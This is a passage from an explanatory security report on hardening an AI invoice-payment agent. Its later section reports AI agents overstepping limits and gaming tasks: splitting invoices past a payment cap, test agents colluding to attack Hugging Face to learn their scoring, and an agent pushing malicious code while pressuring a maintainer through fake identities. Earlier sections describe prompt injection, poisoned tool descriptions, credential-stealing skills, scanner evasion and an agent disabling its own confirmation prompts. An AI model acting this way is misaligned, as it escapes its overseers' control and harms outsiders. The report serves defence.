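Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, analyse such requests using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. According to this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Five parameters describe each flow, and they can also describe the supplier's request:

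| Parameter | What it covers | In the refund request |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who the request really comes from | The supplier wrote the email, but attributes the decision to the head of purchasing |
| Receiver | Who gets the money or information | Whoever holds the account named in the email, which may not be the supplier |
| Subject | Whom the flow concerns | This supplier's balance with the company, or possibly a different supplier's |
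| Information type | What is being sent | A payment order, even if the email calls it a confirmation |
| Transmission principle | The condition that makes the flow acceptable | The approval by the head of purchasing |

A false value for any of these five can make an improper payment look proper. Even with all five right, the assistant still has to judge whether the payment serves the company. For example, a supplier might argue, truthfully or not, that the company will lose its discount if a refund is late.

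### Testing false claims of authority

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this kind of deception with 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair were nearly identical except for one clause. In the attack version, the user had asked only for something like a summary, but the clause claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. In the harmless version, the user had asked the assistant to handle replies, and the clause was neutral.

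Meta's Prompt Guard models could hardly tell the emails apart, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. This result is unsurprising because Prompt Guard 2 looks for explicit attempts to override instructions, and these emails contained none.

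Training against injection made a model more likely to reply to emails that claimed authority. When the user had told it only to read, the base model still replied to 54.0% of these emails, while the SecAlign version, which is trained to ignore injected instructions, replied to 88.2%. A claim of authority is a statement about permission, not a command, which may explain why the training didn't help, but it doesn't explain why the rate rose.

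On AgentDyn, by contrast, the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign had the best balance of any defence tested, completing 55.0% of ordinary tasks while 9.0% of attacks succeeded. But those attacks used a well-known template that presents the injection as an important message, which is much closer to what SecAlign's developers trained it to ignore. A good score against injected commands evidently does little to predict how well a model resists false claims of permission.

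Attack success rates rose much further when the attacker could adapt. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian chose 150 of their scenarios and attacked an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The original emails succeeded 0.67% of the time, but after up to three separate runs of 15 attempts each, attacks succeeded in 145 scenarios (96.7%). Without further changes, the best emails succeeded 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. In a typical failure, the assistant treated a sender's claim about what the user wanted as an instruction from the user.

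Stronger models were available by the end of 2026, and the harmful action was sending a routine reply, which a model may treat less cautiously than a payment. The assistant's system prompt also told it to send emails directly when appropriate, without asking the user. Li and colleagues did something similar on AgentDyn, because agents that stopped to ask for confirmation completed fewer tasks. So neither set of results shows how an agent would perform if it could ask the user.

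Some failures involved no deception. In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's email made one request the user had authorised, such as creating a ticket, and one the user had not, which was to write to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. The invoice assistant's developers should state such limits in the system prompt, which takes little effort, but they shouldn't rely on this as the only control.

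An agent also has to work out which actions its permission covers. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which the user casually delegated one kind of action and someone then requested a different kind. With no earlier requests in the history, three models carried out between 29.9% and 36.2% of these out-of-scope requests. After one to ten legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to about 24% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Earlier legitimate requests therefore help, though an attacker who can influence the history could use it to make later requests seem normal.

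### Is the problem impossible to solve?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests, because an attacker can always make a false claim that would justify the requested action if it were true. An agent must either accept such claims and sometimes obey an attacker, or reject them and sometimes refuse a genuine request.

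They also prove a formal version. Suppose the head of purchasing approved the refund in one situation and did not in another, but the assistant sees exactly the same information in both. Let $p$ be the probability that it pays after seeing that information. Since it can't tell the situations apart, $p$ must be the same in both. The probabilities of the two possible errors therefore add up to 1:

$$\Pr(\text{pay} \mid \text{not approved}) + \Pr(\text{withhold} \mid \text{approved}) = p + (1 - p) = 1$$

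At least one of the errors must have a probability of 50% or more. Better training can change $p$, but not the sum.

The proof is correct, but it depends heavily on the assistant having the same information in both situations. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't shown that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment, and that a trusted verifier would remove the ambiguity. The theorem also doesn't measure how common the errors are or how much harm they do. Holding a genuine refund for a day annoys a supplier, while paying a false one loses €600. A company can reasonably withhold many genuine refunds to avoid paying a few false ones, especially if "withhold" means "hold until someone checks".

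### Checking the claim somewhere else

Suppose the company has an approval system in which only department heads can record approvals, using their own logins. When the supplier's email arrives, ordinary software looks up the refund in that system. It finds a record if the head approved the refund and no record otherwise, so the two situations no longer look the same and the theorem no longer applies to them, however persuasive the email is.

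The lookup has to cover every important detail of the payment. The approval should specify the supplier and the amount, and the account number should still come from the verified supplier record.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows formally why a vague approval is dangerous. In one example, a user approves a reply, and the approval lets the agent make one call to its sending tool with any contents. An injected instruction can use that approval to send private data before the real reply goes out. If the approval covers only the exact call, the software blocks the private data, but a small leak remains. If the private data happens to be identical to the approved reply, the injected call passes the check and the message goes out one step early, so an attacker who can observe the timing learns that the two match.

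Some approvals will not be recorded in any system, perhaps because the head of purchasing agreed to the refund by phone. The clerk can then call the head of purchasing, using a number from the company's own directory. A number in the email would be useless, because anyone who faked the approval could have faked the number too. An email reply is weaker evidence than a call, since a thief may have broken into the head's mailbox.

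If suppliers make 40 such claims a month and each takes ten minutes to check, the clerk spends nearly seven hours checking them, and genuine refunds wait until someone answers the phone. The company also has to maintain the approval system and persuade department heads to use it. As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out, each verification method can check only some of the claims an attacker could make. An approval record, for example, cannot show whether the company would really lose its discount if a refund were late.

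### The case for strict separation

Supporters of strict separation would object that the assistant shouldn't be deciding whether to believe the supplier at all, because an email can inform an agent's reasoning but can never give it more authority. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes an agent that has permission only to read a design document. If the document contains an instruction to change the company's software, the authorisation system blocks the change, whatever the model has concluded. If the task does require a change, the planning agent delegates it separately to a coding agent, and the system checks that permission for the change traces back to the user. Similarly, the invoice assistant could draft a refund request for the head of purchasing to authorise.

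*Bounded Agents* (2026) makes the same case more forcefully, treating the harm from prompt injection as largely a problem of authorisation. Its system blocks combinations of actions that would let an agent take data out. In tests on AgentDojo and on 544 data-stealing cases from another benchmark, no theft succeeded, but utility fell by 8.6 percentage points.

Under an even stricter rule, once an agent has read anything untrusted, the software permanently revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call. Dongol proves that the agent then leaks nothing that it wouldn't also leak, under the same restrictions, if its model never obeyed outside text. The proof assumes that a trusted program carries out a fixed plan, that each injection consists of a single call, and that the timing of the model's obedience doesn't depend on secrets. It covers only leaks, so it doesn't address injections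 that make a false payment without revealing anything. The rule also stops the agent from replying to an email it has read if the sending tool is among those revoked. As Dongol notes, a system that refuses every call would pass the same security test, so a company has to measure separately how useful its system is.

Strict separation is still subject to the trade-off in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem. It sets $p$ to zero, so the assistant will never pay a genuine refund based on an email alone. This is sensible for refunds, because a wrong payment is costly and a person can issue the genuine ones. But it works poorly when the user has deliberately asked the agent to follow someone else's instructions, as in the example of Alice's email.

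### Writing a policy for each task

The user's own request often shows what an agent should be allowed to do. Sending money is appropriate if the user asked for a refund, but not if they asked for a summary of the inbox. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposed having a language model write a policy for each task from the request and other trusted information, such as the user's list of contacts. Like ROPE's router, this model never reads incoming emails. Ordinary software then enforces the policy.

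In a small test with 20 office tasks, an agent completed an average of 14.0 with no policy, 12.0 with these policies and none with a fixed policy that prohibited all changes. The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward security messages. The policies prevented this except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledged that their system would struggle with a request to carry out whatever tasks a manager's email contains, because the policy's author can't see the email.

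*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later system that Bagdasarian also worked on, addressed this with policies that depend on what the agent has already done. If a user asks the agent to refund the person who sent them money last week, the policy requires the agent to fetch the transaction list first. It then permits a payment only to a sender on that list and for an amount that appears there. A list of permitted tools alone would have allowed any payment to any account.

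When a user tells the agent to do the tasks on a particular web page, Sapien at first allows it only to fetch that page. Sapien then writes a further policy from the page's contents, treating them as though the user had typed them. This respects the user's wishes, but it also lets anyone who can edit the page choose the tasks. The clerk should therefore never give a supplier's email this authority.

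Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent and asked whether the policy still allowed any way to achieve the attacker's goal. Depending on the model, Sapien's policies ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 82.7% to 86.8% for lists of permitted tools. On a benchmark of longer tasks, where the attacks used tools that the task needed, Sapien's policies ruled out 64.6% of attacks and the tool lists ruled out 32.4%. Most of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of text, such as the contents of a message, and exact rules can't judge meaning.

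With Sapien, agents completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Some failures came from policies that were too literal. For example, a policy could reject a booking at "London Luxury" because the user had written "London Luxury Hotel". Writing the policies was also slow. The average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12 to 62 seconds without a policy.

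ARGUS, which Weng and colleagues built, instead examines the evidence for each action. It derives a few limits from the user's request and marks passages in the fetched text as benign or anomalous. Before any action that changes something, it checks that the benign passages alone justify the action and that the action stays within the limits. If a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill and someone has added a note to the bill requesting a second payment, the rest of the bill supports only the first payment. In 320 such attacks, ARGUS cut the success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%, completed 87.5% of ordinary tasks and used 24% more tokens. But these attacks added false text to otherwise genuine material. If the supplier's whole refund email is false, there may be no genuine passage to contradict it.

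Checks that look only for the influence of outside text, such as AttriGuard, have a different weakness, because authorised actions can also depend on outside text. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) compared two versions of 24 authorised actions, one in which the user supplied a necessary detail and one in which a legitimate tool result did. The second version looked more like an attack in all 24 cases, even though the user had authorised the same action.

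*DRIFT* (2025) warns that if policies can change as the agent learns more, an attacker may be able to manipulate the policy itself. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, think that complex tasks make such changes unavoidable. They recommend that any model judging a change should see only narrow, structured information, and that people should decide truly ambiguous cases, since even a perfect model can't know, for instance, which emails a particular user considers urgent. The rules in *ClawGuard* (2026) similarly queue an action for the user when it is unclear whether the task requires it.

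For the invoice assistant, writing a new policy for each task makes most sense when the clerk's request is unusual. Refunds are common enough that the company can write one rule and reuse it. A supplier's email can prompt the software to look for an approval, but the payment goes ahead only if the approval system contains one.

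## Choosing an agent's tools and limiting its access

Requiring a recorded approval for every refund protects the company only if the assistant can't bypass that requirement. An attacker can get around it if the assistant's login can also edit the approval records, or if the attacker supplied one of the assistant's tools. The company therefore has to decide which tools the assistant may use and what each tool can access.

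### Approving tools and their versions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that agents use only tools on an approved list, which should specify the version of each tool. A new version may contain different code, so it should stay off the list until someone has examined it. The agencies also recommend a register of third-party components. For the invoice assistant, each entry could give the tool's maker, its approved version, the data it can reach and the employee responsible for it.

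A software bill of materials lists the components inside each tool. If someone discovers a flaw in a common library for reading PDF files, the company can search these lists to check whether the assistant's invoice reader contains that library.

Even with a list of approved tools, a developer can install the wrong one, because attackers publish malicious tools under names that closely resemble those of legitimate ones. Some tools also download new packages while they run, so their version number doesn't determine which code runs. Reviewers should therefore record exactly where each tool came from and turn off automatic downloads.

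The tool's description also needs review. The agencies warn that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and they recommend a standard format without persuasive language. A company with only a few tools can write the descriptions itself.

### The Model Context Protocol and poisoned descriptions

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 so that developers would not have to write a new connection for every tool. A tool's maker provides an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools. The agent's software connects to the server and receives a list of these tools, with each tool's name, description in ordinary language and arguments. The software puts this list in the model's context window and passes the model's tool calls to the server.

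A tool's description contains instructions for when and how to use the tool, so the model has to act on it to some extent. But the description is also text from an outside party, and it enters the context before the agent reads any email.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes how instructions hidden in a tool's description can make an agent leak private data. Invariant Labs built a tool that added two numbers, hid instructions in its description, and connected it to Cursor, a popular coding agent. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read the user's configuration file and a private login key, then sent both to the tool's maker in an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation box did not show everything the agent was about to send.

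In a second experiment, the researchers connected the agent to a trusted server with an email tool and to a malicious server whose tool description contained false instructions about sending email. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. It did this without calling the malicious tool, so a list of its tool calls would have included only the trusted email tool.

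The company has to review its tools as a set. Even a harmless-looking currency converter can influence payments through its description if it shares a context window with the payment tool.

A server can also change a description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs recommends fixing the approved version with a hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes if the text does. The company would store each hash and recalculate it whenever the assistant connects. If the hash had changed, the software would withhold the tool until someone had read the new description. *MCP Tool Poisoning* (2025), a shorter account of the same research, argues that descriptions deserve as much scrutiny as untrusted code.

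A matching hash does not show that the original description was honest. If the tool runs on its maker's server, the maker can also change what the tool does without changing the description.

Invariant Labs, which makes security products for agents, demonstrated the attack on a single product in April 2025, so its experiments are weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed now. But the weakness comes from putting outside descriptions in the context window, which other agent software also does.

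### Malicious add-ons in a public marketplace

Criminals have already distributed malicious agent add-ons on a large scale. Users of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, can extend it with "skills", which are packages of written instructions that often include code. According to Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026), 341 of the 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, were malicious, and 335 of those seemed to belong to one campaign.

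Most of these skills were presented as something useful, such as a video summariser or a cryptocurrency wallet tracker, and came with instructions to install another program first. That program stole passwords and other data. Seventeen skills were advertised as connecting the agent to Google's email, calendar and documents. Another, disguised as a weather tool, sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address. By 16 February 2026 the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones.

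Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. Koi's first count was about 12% of the marketplace. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from a much larger snapshot of 98,380 skills and reports 157 malicious ones, or 0.16%. It counts only skills whose harmful behaviour the researchers confirmed, so the two figures measure different things and neither gives a general rate.

A marketplace's own security checks are not enough to keep out malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of about 150,000 skills from seven registries. The researchers' detector flagged 620, and a manual review confirmed 400 as malicious. Of these, 262 came from three registries that already had security checks.

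ClawHub added automated scanning after the first reports, but Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. One contained 22 megabytes of padding, which made it too large for many scanners to process. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

Another of the five skills was presented as giving advice on banks and brokers. Each time it ran, it fetched a list of products from its publisher's server and instructed the agent to recommend them using links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without changing the installed file, so pinning the skill to one version would not have helped.

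Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills, and its products now include Koi's, so these two companies are not independent sources. However, the academic studies also found hundreds of malicious skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analyses 703 from ClawHub and concludes that most are familiar kinds of software fraud. A few exploit the agent itself. A single use of one such skill was enough to make every later session fetch and run the attacker's code.

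The invoice assistant needs to read emails, look up contracts, keep notes and prepare payments. The company's developers can write tools for all of this, so they have no good reason to install anything from a public marketplace.

### The confused deputy

A malicious tool may still get through, and the damage then depends on what the agent has permission to do. In the six agencies' procurement scenario, an attacker who takes over a minor tool has no right to approve payments but can act through the agent, which does. This makes the agent a "confused deputy". The organisation checked the agent's permissions only at deployment, and other agents now trust whatever it produces.

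An ordinary employee can exploit an agent in the same way. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security patches has permission to change files across the company's devices. A malicious insider outside the IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which the insider could not have done directly.

In both scenarios, the system that carries out the action checks the agent's permissions but not those of the person behind the request. The company can limit the damage by giving the agent fewer permissions and by checking the authority of the person it is acting for.

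Giving an agent only the access it needs is fairly easy when it does one job. An essay published by O'Reilly points out that this is harder with a general agent, because a user might ask it to summarise a file, run code and query company data in one session. The essay proposes attaching permissions to actions instead of agents. The agent would start without dangerous permissions and request one for each action that needed it. A fixed rule would determine whether the request was granted, and the permission would expire when the action finished.

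The invoice assistant does much the same work every week, so its developers can decide most of its permissions in advance. Only payments need permission each time.

### Giving each agent its own identity

To apply these limits, the company's systems have to identify the agent making each request. The agencies recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic identity. The software around the model signs requests with a secret key, and the accounting system checks the signature with a matching public key. The secret key should never enter the context window, where an injected instruction could get the model to reveal it.

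If the invoice assistant and a travel-booking agent have separate keys, the company can tell which of them prepared a payment and can block one without blocking the other. It could do neither if they shared a password. The agencies also recommend keeping a register of agents, refusing any key that is not in it, and regularly checking it against the agents that are running.

Credentials should expire when the job is finished. If the weekly payment run takes half an hour, a credential stolen during the run stops working within that time, whereas a stolen password works until someone notices the theft and changes it.

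The credential should also identify the person who delegated the work. When the clerk starts the payment run, the company's identity system could issue one that identifies the assistant as acting for this clerk, on this task, until noon. The accounting system would then permit only what both the clerk and the assistant are allowed to do. If the clerk is not allowed to change a supplier's bank details, the assistant cannot change them for the clerk. The agencies add that an agent should never be able to change its own privileges, and that when one agent passes authority to another, the grant should expire and be recorded.

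The systems also have to check permissions at every call. In a third scenario from the agencies, a customer support agent keeps relying on the authorisation it received at start-up. An attacker takes over its scheduling component, uses the old authorisation to reach customer accounts, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend a central service that approves or refuses each request as it arrives. If the company suspends a supplier halfway through the payment run, the next attempt to pay that supplier should fail.

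Checking a user's permissions does not stop an attack when that user has broad access. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) found that four of five models could leak private data despite per-user database permissions, when a privileged user's request happened to retrieve planted text. The agent's credential should therefore cover only the current task, not everything the user is allowed to do.

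### Standards for agent identity

A company can build much of this from existing standards, including several that the agencies recommend. Public key infrastructure links cryptographic keys to identities. Mutual TLS makes both ends of a connection prove who they are. OAuth 2 lets users give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. All of these are older than today's agents. The agencies caution that the relevant standards are still immature and that controls designed for people do not always work for agents.

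NIST, the US standards agency, is considering how to adapt them. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, asks basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

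The project was still at an early stage in mid-November 2026. Its web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) NIST had published a summary of the responses but not a draft description of the project. A buyer should therefore ask which existing standards an agent-identity product supports, and be sceptical of any vendor's claim to follow finished NIST guidance from this project.

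### Sandboxes and network limits

An agent that can run code needs a further limit, because permission to run a program does little to limit what the program does. One such limit is a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses the code can reach. The restriction has to come from outside the agent, which could otherwise be tricked into removing it. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, cite a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot, in which planted text could make the coding agent edit its own settings so that it no longer asked the user to confirm commands.

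Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes a detailed design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. It has four layers:

- Each agent runs in gVisor, a sandbox that intercepts the agent's requests to the operating system.
- A separate program, the credential proxy, holds all the passwords and keys. The agent sends it a request without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request.
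- A network allow list specifies which outside services each type of agent can contact.
- Labels in the prompt distinguish trusted information about a message's sender from untrusted content.

Maiti considers the fourth layer the weakest because it depends on the model following instructions. The sandbox adds two to five milliseconds to each new connection, which hardly matters when a model takes half a second to three seconds to respond. It also makes reading files 20% to 40% slower.

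The company had good reason to want a credential proxy. An audit in March 2026 found 12 keys in one agent's start-up file, a cloud service key in another's, and two configuration files full of credentials that any program on the same machine could read. The company fixed these four problems the same day, but four less serious ones remained open.

The paper is much weaker as evidence that the design stops attacks. Maiti presents the four layers as deployed but later calls the full system a "migration target". The paper also refers to a 90-day deployment, but the dated steps cover only about five weeks. In the abstract, Maiti claims that the design covers all eleven attack patterns from an earlier study, but the main text puts the number at nine. One of those nine was a case of agents helping each other solve a problem, not an attack. Maiti matched the defences to the attacks on paper and gives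 no results from trying the attacks.

The design is still worth copying, especially the credential proxy. An attacker who took control of the invoice assistant could misuse the proxy while the assistant was running, but could not steal the accounting system's password and use it elsewhere.

Network allow lists need regular maintenance. The O'Reilly essay describes how, in 2025, researchers at the security company Noma found a way to steal customer data through Salesforce's Agentforce. Salesforce's list of trusted addresses still included an expired domain. The researchers bought it for about five dollars and could then send stolen data to it.

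An entry can also be too broad. Maiti's list for operations agents includes the messaging services Slack and Telegram. Unit 42 describes malicious skills that used Telegram to send out stolen cryptocurrency keys, and a rule that allows all connections to Telegram cannot distinguish the company's account from the attacker's. The invoice assistant does not need a messaging service, so its list should not include any.

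### Enforcement in the operating system

A fixed sandbox applies the same limits to every task. Kashyap and colleagues built Argus, a system for Linux that takes the user's request into account. It is unrelated to Weng and colleagues' ARGUS defence. Argus works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program must send the kernel a request, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or use the network.

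Argus first records the user's request and has a language model list the files and websites it mentions. Ordinary software then removes any item that does not appear word for word in the request. Text from emails or web pages can never add to the list. If the user asks for a summary of a report, the agent may read the report but not delete it.

Argus then monitors the agent and every program it starts. The agent can read ordinary files and write in its own work folder immediately. Argus pauses riskier actions, such as sending data over the network or deleting a file that existed before the session, and allows those that match the list. A second language model judges the rest and must be at least 70% confident before it approves an action.

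Argus also tracks sensitive data. Once a program has read a password file, that program and any others it passes data to can no longer send data freely, even to addresses on the company's allow list. If Argus rejects an action, it stops only the program responsible, and the agent can try another way to finish its task. After ten rejections, Argus ends the session.

The team tested Argus on 126 attacks and 43 harmless tasks, using an agent that ran real commands. They tried each attack five times and counted it as successful if it worked at least once.

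| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The 38.9% for GPT-5.1 with Argus is probably too low for a fair comparison. The detailed results show that 49 of 126 attacks succeeded, but the figures without Argus leave out 15 attacks that tried to shut down the monitoring. On the remaining 111 attacks, the rate with Argus would be 44.1%. Even so, Argus more than halved GPT-5.1's attack success rate, and the agents completed almost as many tasks as without it.

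Argus was best at stopping actions that were unusual at the operating-system level. It cut the success rate of attackers trying to run their own commands through GPT-5.1 from 100% to zero. Attacks that arrived through files, search results and web pages still succeeded 53% to 80% of the time on every model except Claude Opus 4.7, because they used the same kinds of file and network access as legitimate work.

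Six more attacks targeted Argus's rules for network connections. Argus did not reduce their success on three of the four models, and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the number that worked rose from two to three. Six attacks are too few for a reliable rate, but the result is a reason not to rely on Argus alone. None of the attacks that tried to shut down the monitoring succeeded.

With GPT-5.1, Argus stopped 61.1% of the attacks and CaMeL stopped 54.8%. The agent completed 98.2% of its tasks with Argus and 77.0% with CaMeL. However, the team designed this benchmark for operating-system-level defences, so it may favour Argus. Argus looks like a useful extra layer for a coding agent that runs many commands. The invoice assistant would gain less because it does not need to run commands.

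### What a sandbox cannot contain

A sandbox can stop the invoice assistant from contacting an unknown server, but it has to let the assistant contact the accounting system. A fraudulent payment uses the same approved connection as a genuine one, and the money moves outside the sandbox. Kashyap and colleagues state that Argus is not guaranteed to stop attacks that use only authorised operations.

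The accounting system therefore needs its own limits. In an example from the O'Reilly essay, an agent can approve invoices only from registered vendors and only up to $50,000, and a person has to approve anything above $10,000. When the agent proposes to pay $1.2 million, ordinary software rejects the payment, regardless of why the agent proposed it.

As well as limiting each payment, the company should limit the total for each week and for each supplier, because an attacker can split a large sum into smaller payments. If the limit on each payment were €10,000, twenty payments of €9,900 would stay below it and cost the company €198,000.

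Suppose the developers first connected the invoice assistant through the accounts department's shared login. The assistant's tools only read emails and prepare payments, but the login gives access to everything the department can do, and a malicious add-on or a thief with the password could use all of it. The table shows which access the company could remove.

| Access | Before | Worst outcome | After | Worst outcome |
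|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Read, send and delete anything in the accounts mailbox | An attacker writes to suppliers in the company's name and deletes the evidence | Read new messages in the invoices folder | False invoices mislead the assistant |
| Contracts | Read and edit all of them | An attacker steals every price or raises a payment limit | Read the terms of suppliers with an invoice that week | An attacker learns those suppliers' terms |
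| Bank details | Read and edit | Future payments to a real supplier go to a thief | None; the accounting system fills in the verified account number | The assistant selects the wrong supplier |
| Payments | Prepare and release any amount to any account | A thief empties the company's account | Prepare payments to verified suppliers, up to €10,000 each and €50,000 a week | Up to €50,000 of wrong payments await release |
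| Notes | Read and change all notes | A false note affects payments for months | Add comments that payments cannot draw on | A false comment misleads a clerk |
| Network | Any address | Everything the assistant can read leaves the company | The model provider and the company's own mail, contract and accounting systems | Data leaves through one of these services |
| Tools | Anything a user installs | An add-on uses all the access above | Four tools written by the company, in fixed versions | A faulty or tampered tool misuses the reduced access |
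| Credentials | A shared password | A thief uses it until someone changes it | A credential for one clerk and one payment run | A thief uses it until the run ends |

The company should start by removing the assistant's rights to edit bank details and release payments. It needs neither to prepare a payment, and together they let an attacker send money to a new account without anyone else taking part. Restricting access to the contracts takes more work, because the software has to match each invoice to a supplier before granting it.

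The assistant will be somewhat less convenient. A clerk will have to enter changes to bank details, and an invoice for €12,000 will need separate handling even if it is genuine. If clerks regularly run into a limit, the company should review the rejected payments and adjust that limit rather than give the assistant the shared login again, which would restore every permission in the "before" column.

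## Deciding what an agent may do alone, watching it and stopping it

With reduced access, the invoice assistant can still prepare up to €50,000 of wrong payments in a week, even if nobody attacks it. The company has to decide which of the remaining actions the assistant may take alone. It also needs a way to notice a bad action quickly and stop the next one.

### Harm without an attacker

Sometimes an agent misreads its instructions. If the clerk asks the assistant to pay all of one supplier's outstanding invoices without mentioning that the company is disputing one of them, the assistant may pay that one too.

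An agent can also take a shortcut that technically achieves the user's goal but goes against its intention, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies call specification gaming. Suppose the clerk wants every invoice ready for payment by Friday, and one is for €12,000, above the assistant's limit of €10,000 per payment. The assistant could prepare two payments of €6,000. A filter would find no injection, the account number would be genuine, and the company does owe the money. But the invoice would not get the separate handling that the limit was supposed to ensure. To prevent this, the accounting system has to apply the limit to each invoice as well as to each payment.

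GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) describes an AI assistant that made changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The user had asked for bookings but hadn't explicitly approved either action. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) advised people to review and approve what their agents do, particularly when these deal with other companies' services or with other users. The customer who lost a place on the list was neither the agent's user nor its maker, so a company that ranks its agent's actions by harm should count harm to outsiders too.

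### Two tests that went wrong

Investigators have documented two more serious cases in detail. Both happened in July 2026 during tests of agents' hacking ability, in which the testers had deliberately left off safeguards that normally restrict such behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed out in a notice about the first case that these conditions don't reflect normal deployment. An accounts department shouldn't expect its assistant to behave this badly, but it can learn from what the agents did when they struggled to finish a task by permitted means.

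In the first case, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. Many had impossible tasks, which the test's developers had not intended. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway.

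These counts are approximate. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The second case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

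Here too, mistakes in the setup sometimes led an agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but this only partly explains the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed. AISI had also given the agents internet access on purpose and hadn't specifically told them to avoid deceiving people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions three other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet.

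It isn't clear what the agent in the AISI case believed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged the software website to be "genuinely real", yet it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI said in its August report that the evidence was mixed and that it couldn't yet tell when the agent understood it was acting in the real world. AISI had seen only a few such events, under very specific conditions, so it didn't know how likely this behaviour is elsewhere. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack.

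The developers should make "I couldn't do this" an acceptable result for the invoice assistant. The clerk could ask it to prepare the payments it can and list the rest with reasons, instead of demanding that every invoice be ready by Friday. The system prompt should also state what the assistant must not do, such as splitting an invoice. But some agents in these tests went ahead with actions they had recognised as out of scope, so the accounting system has to enforce any important prohibition.

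### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

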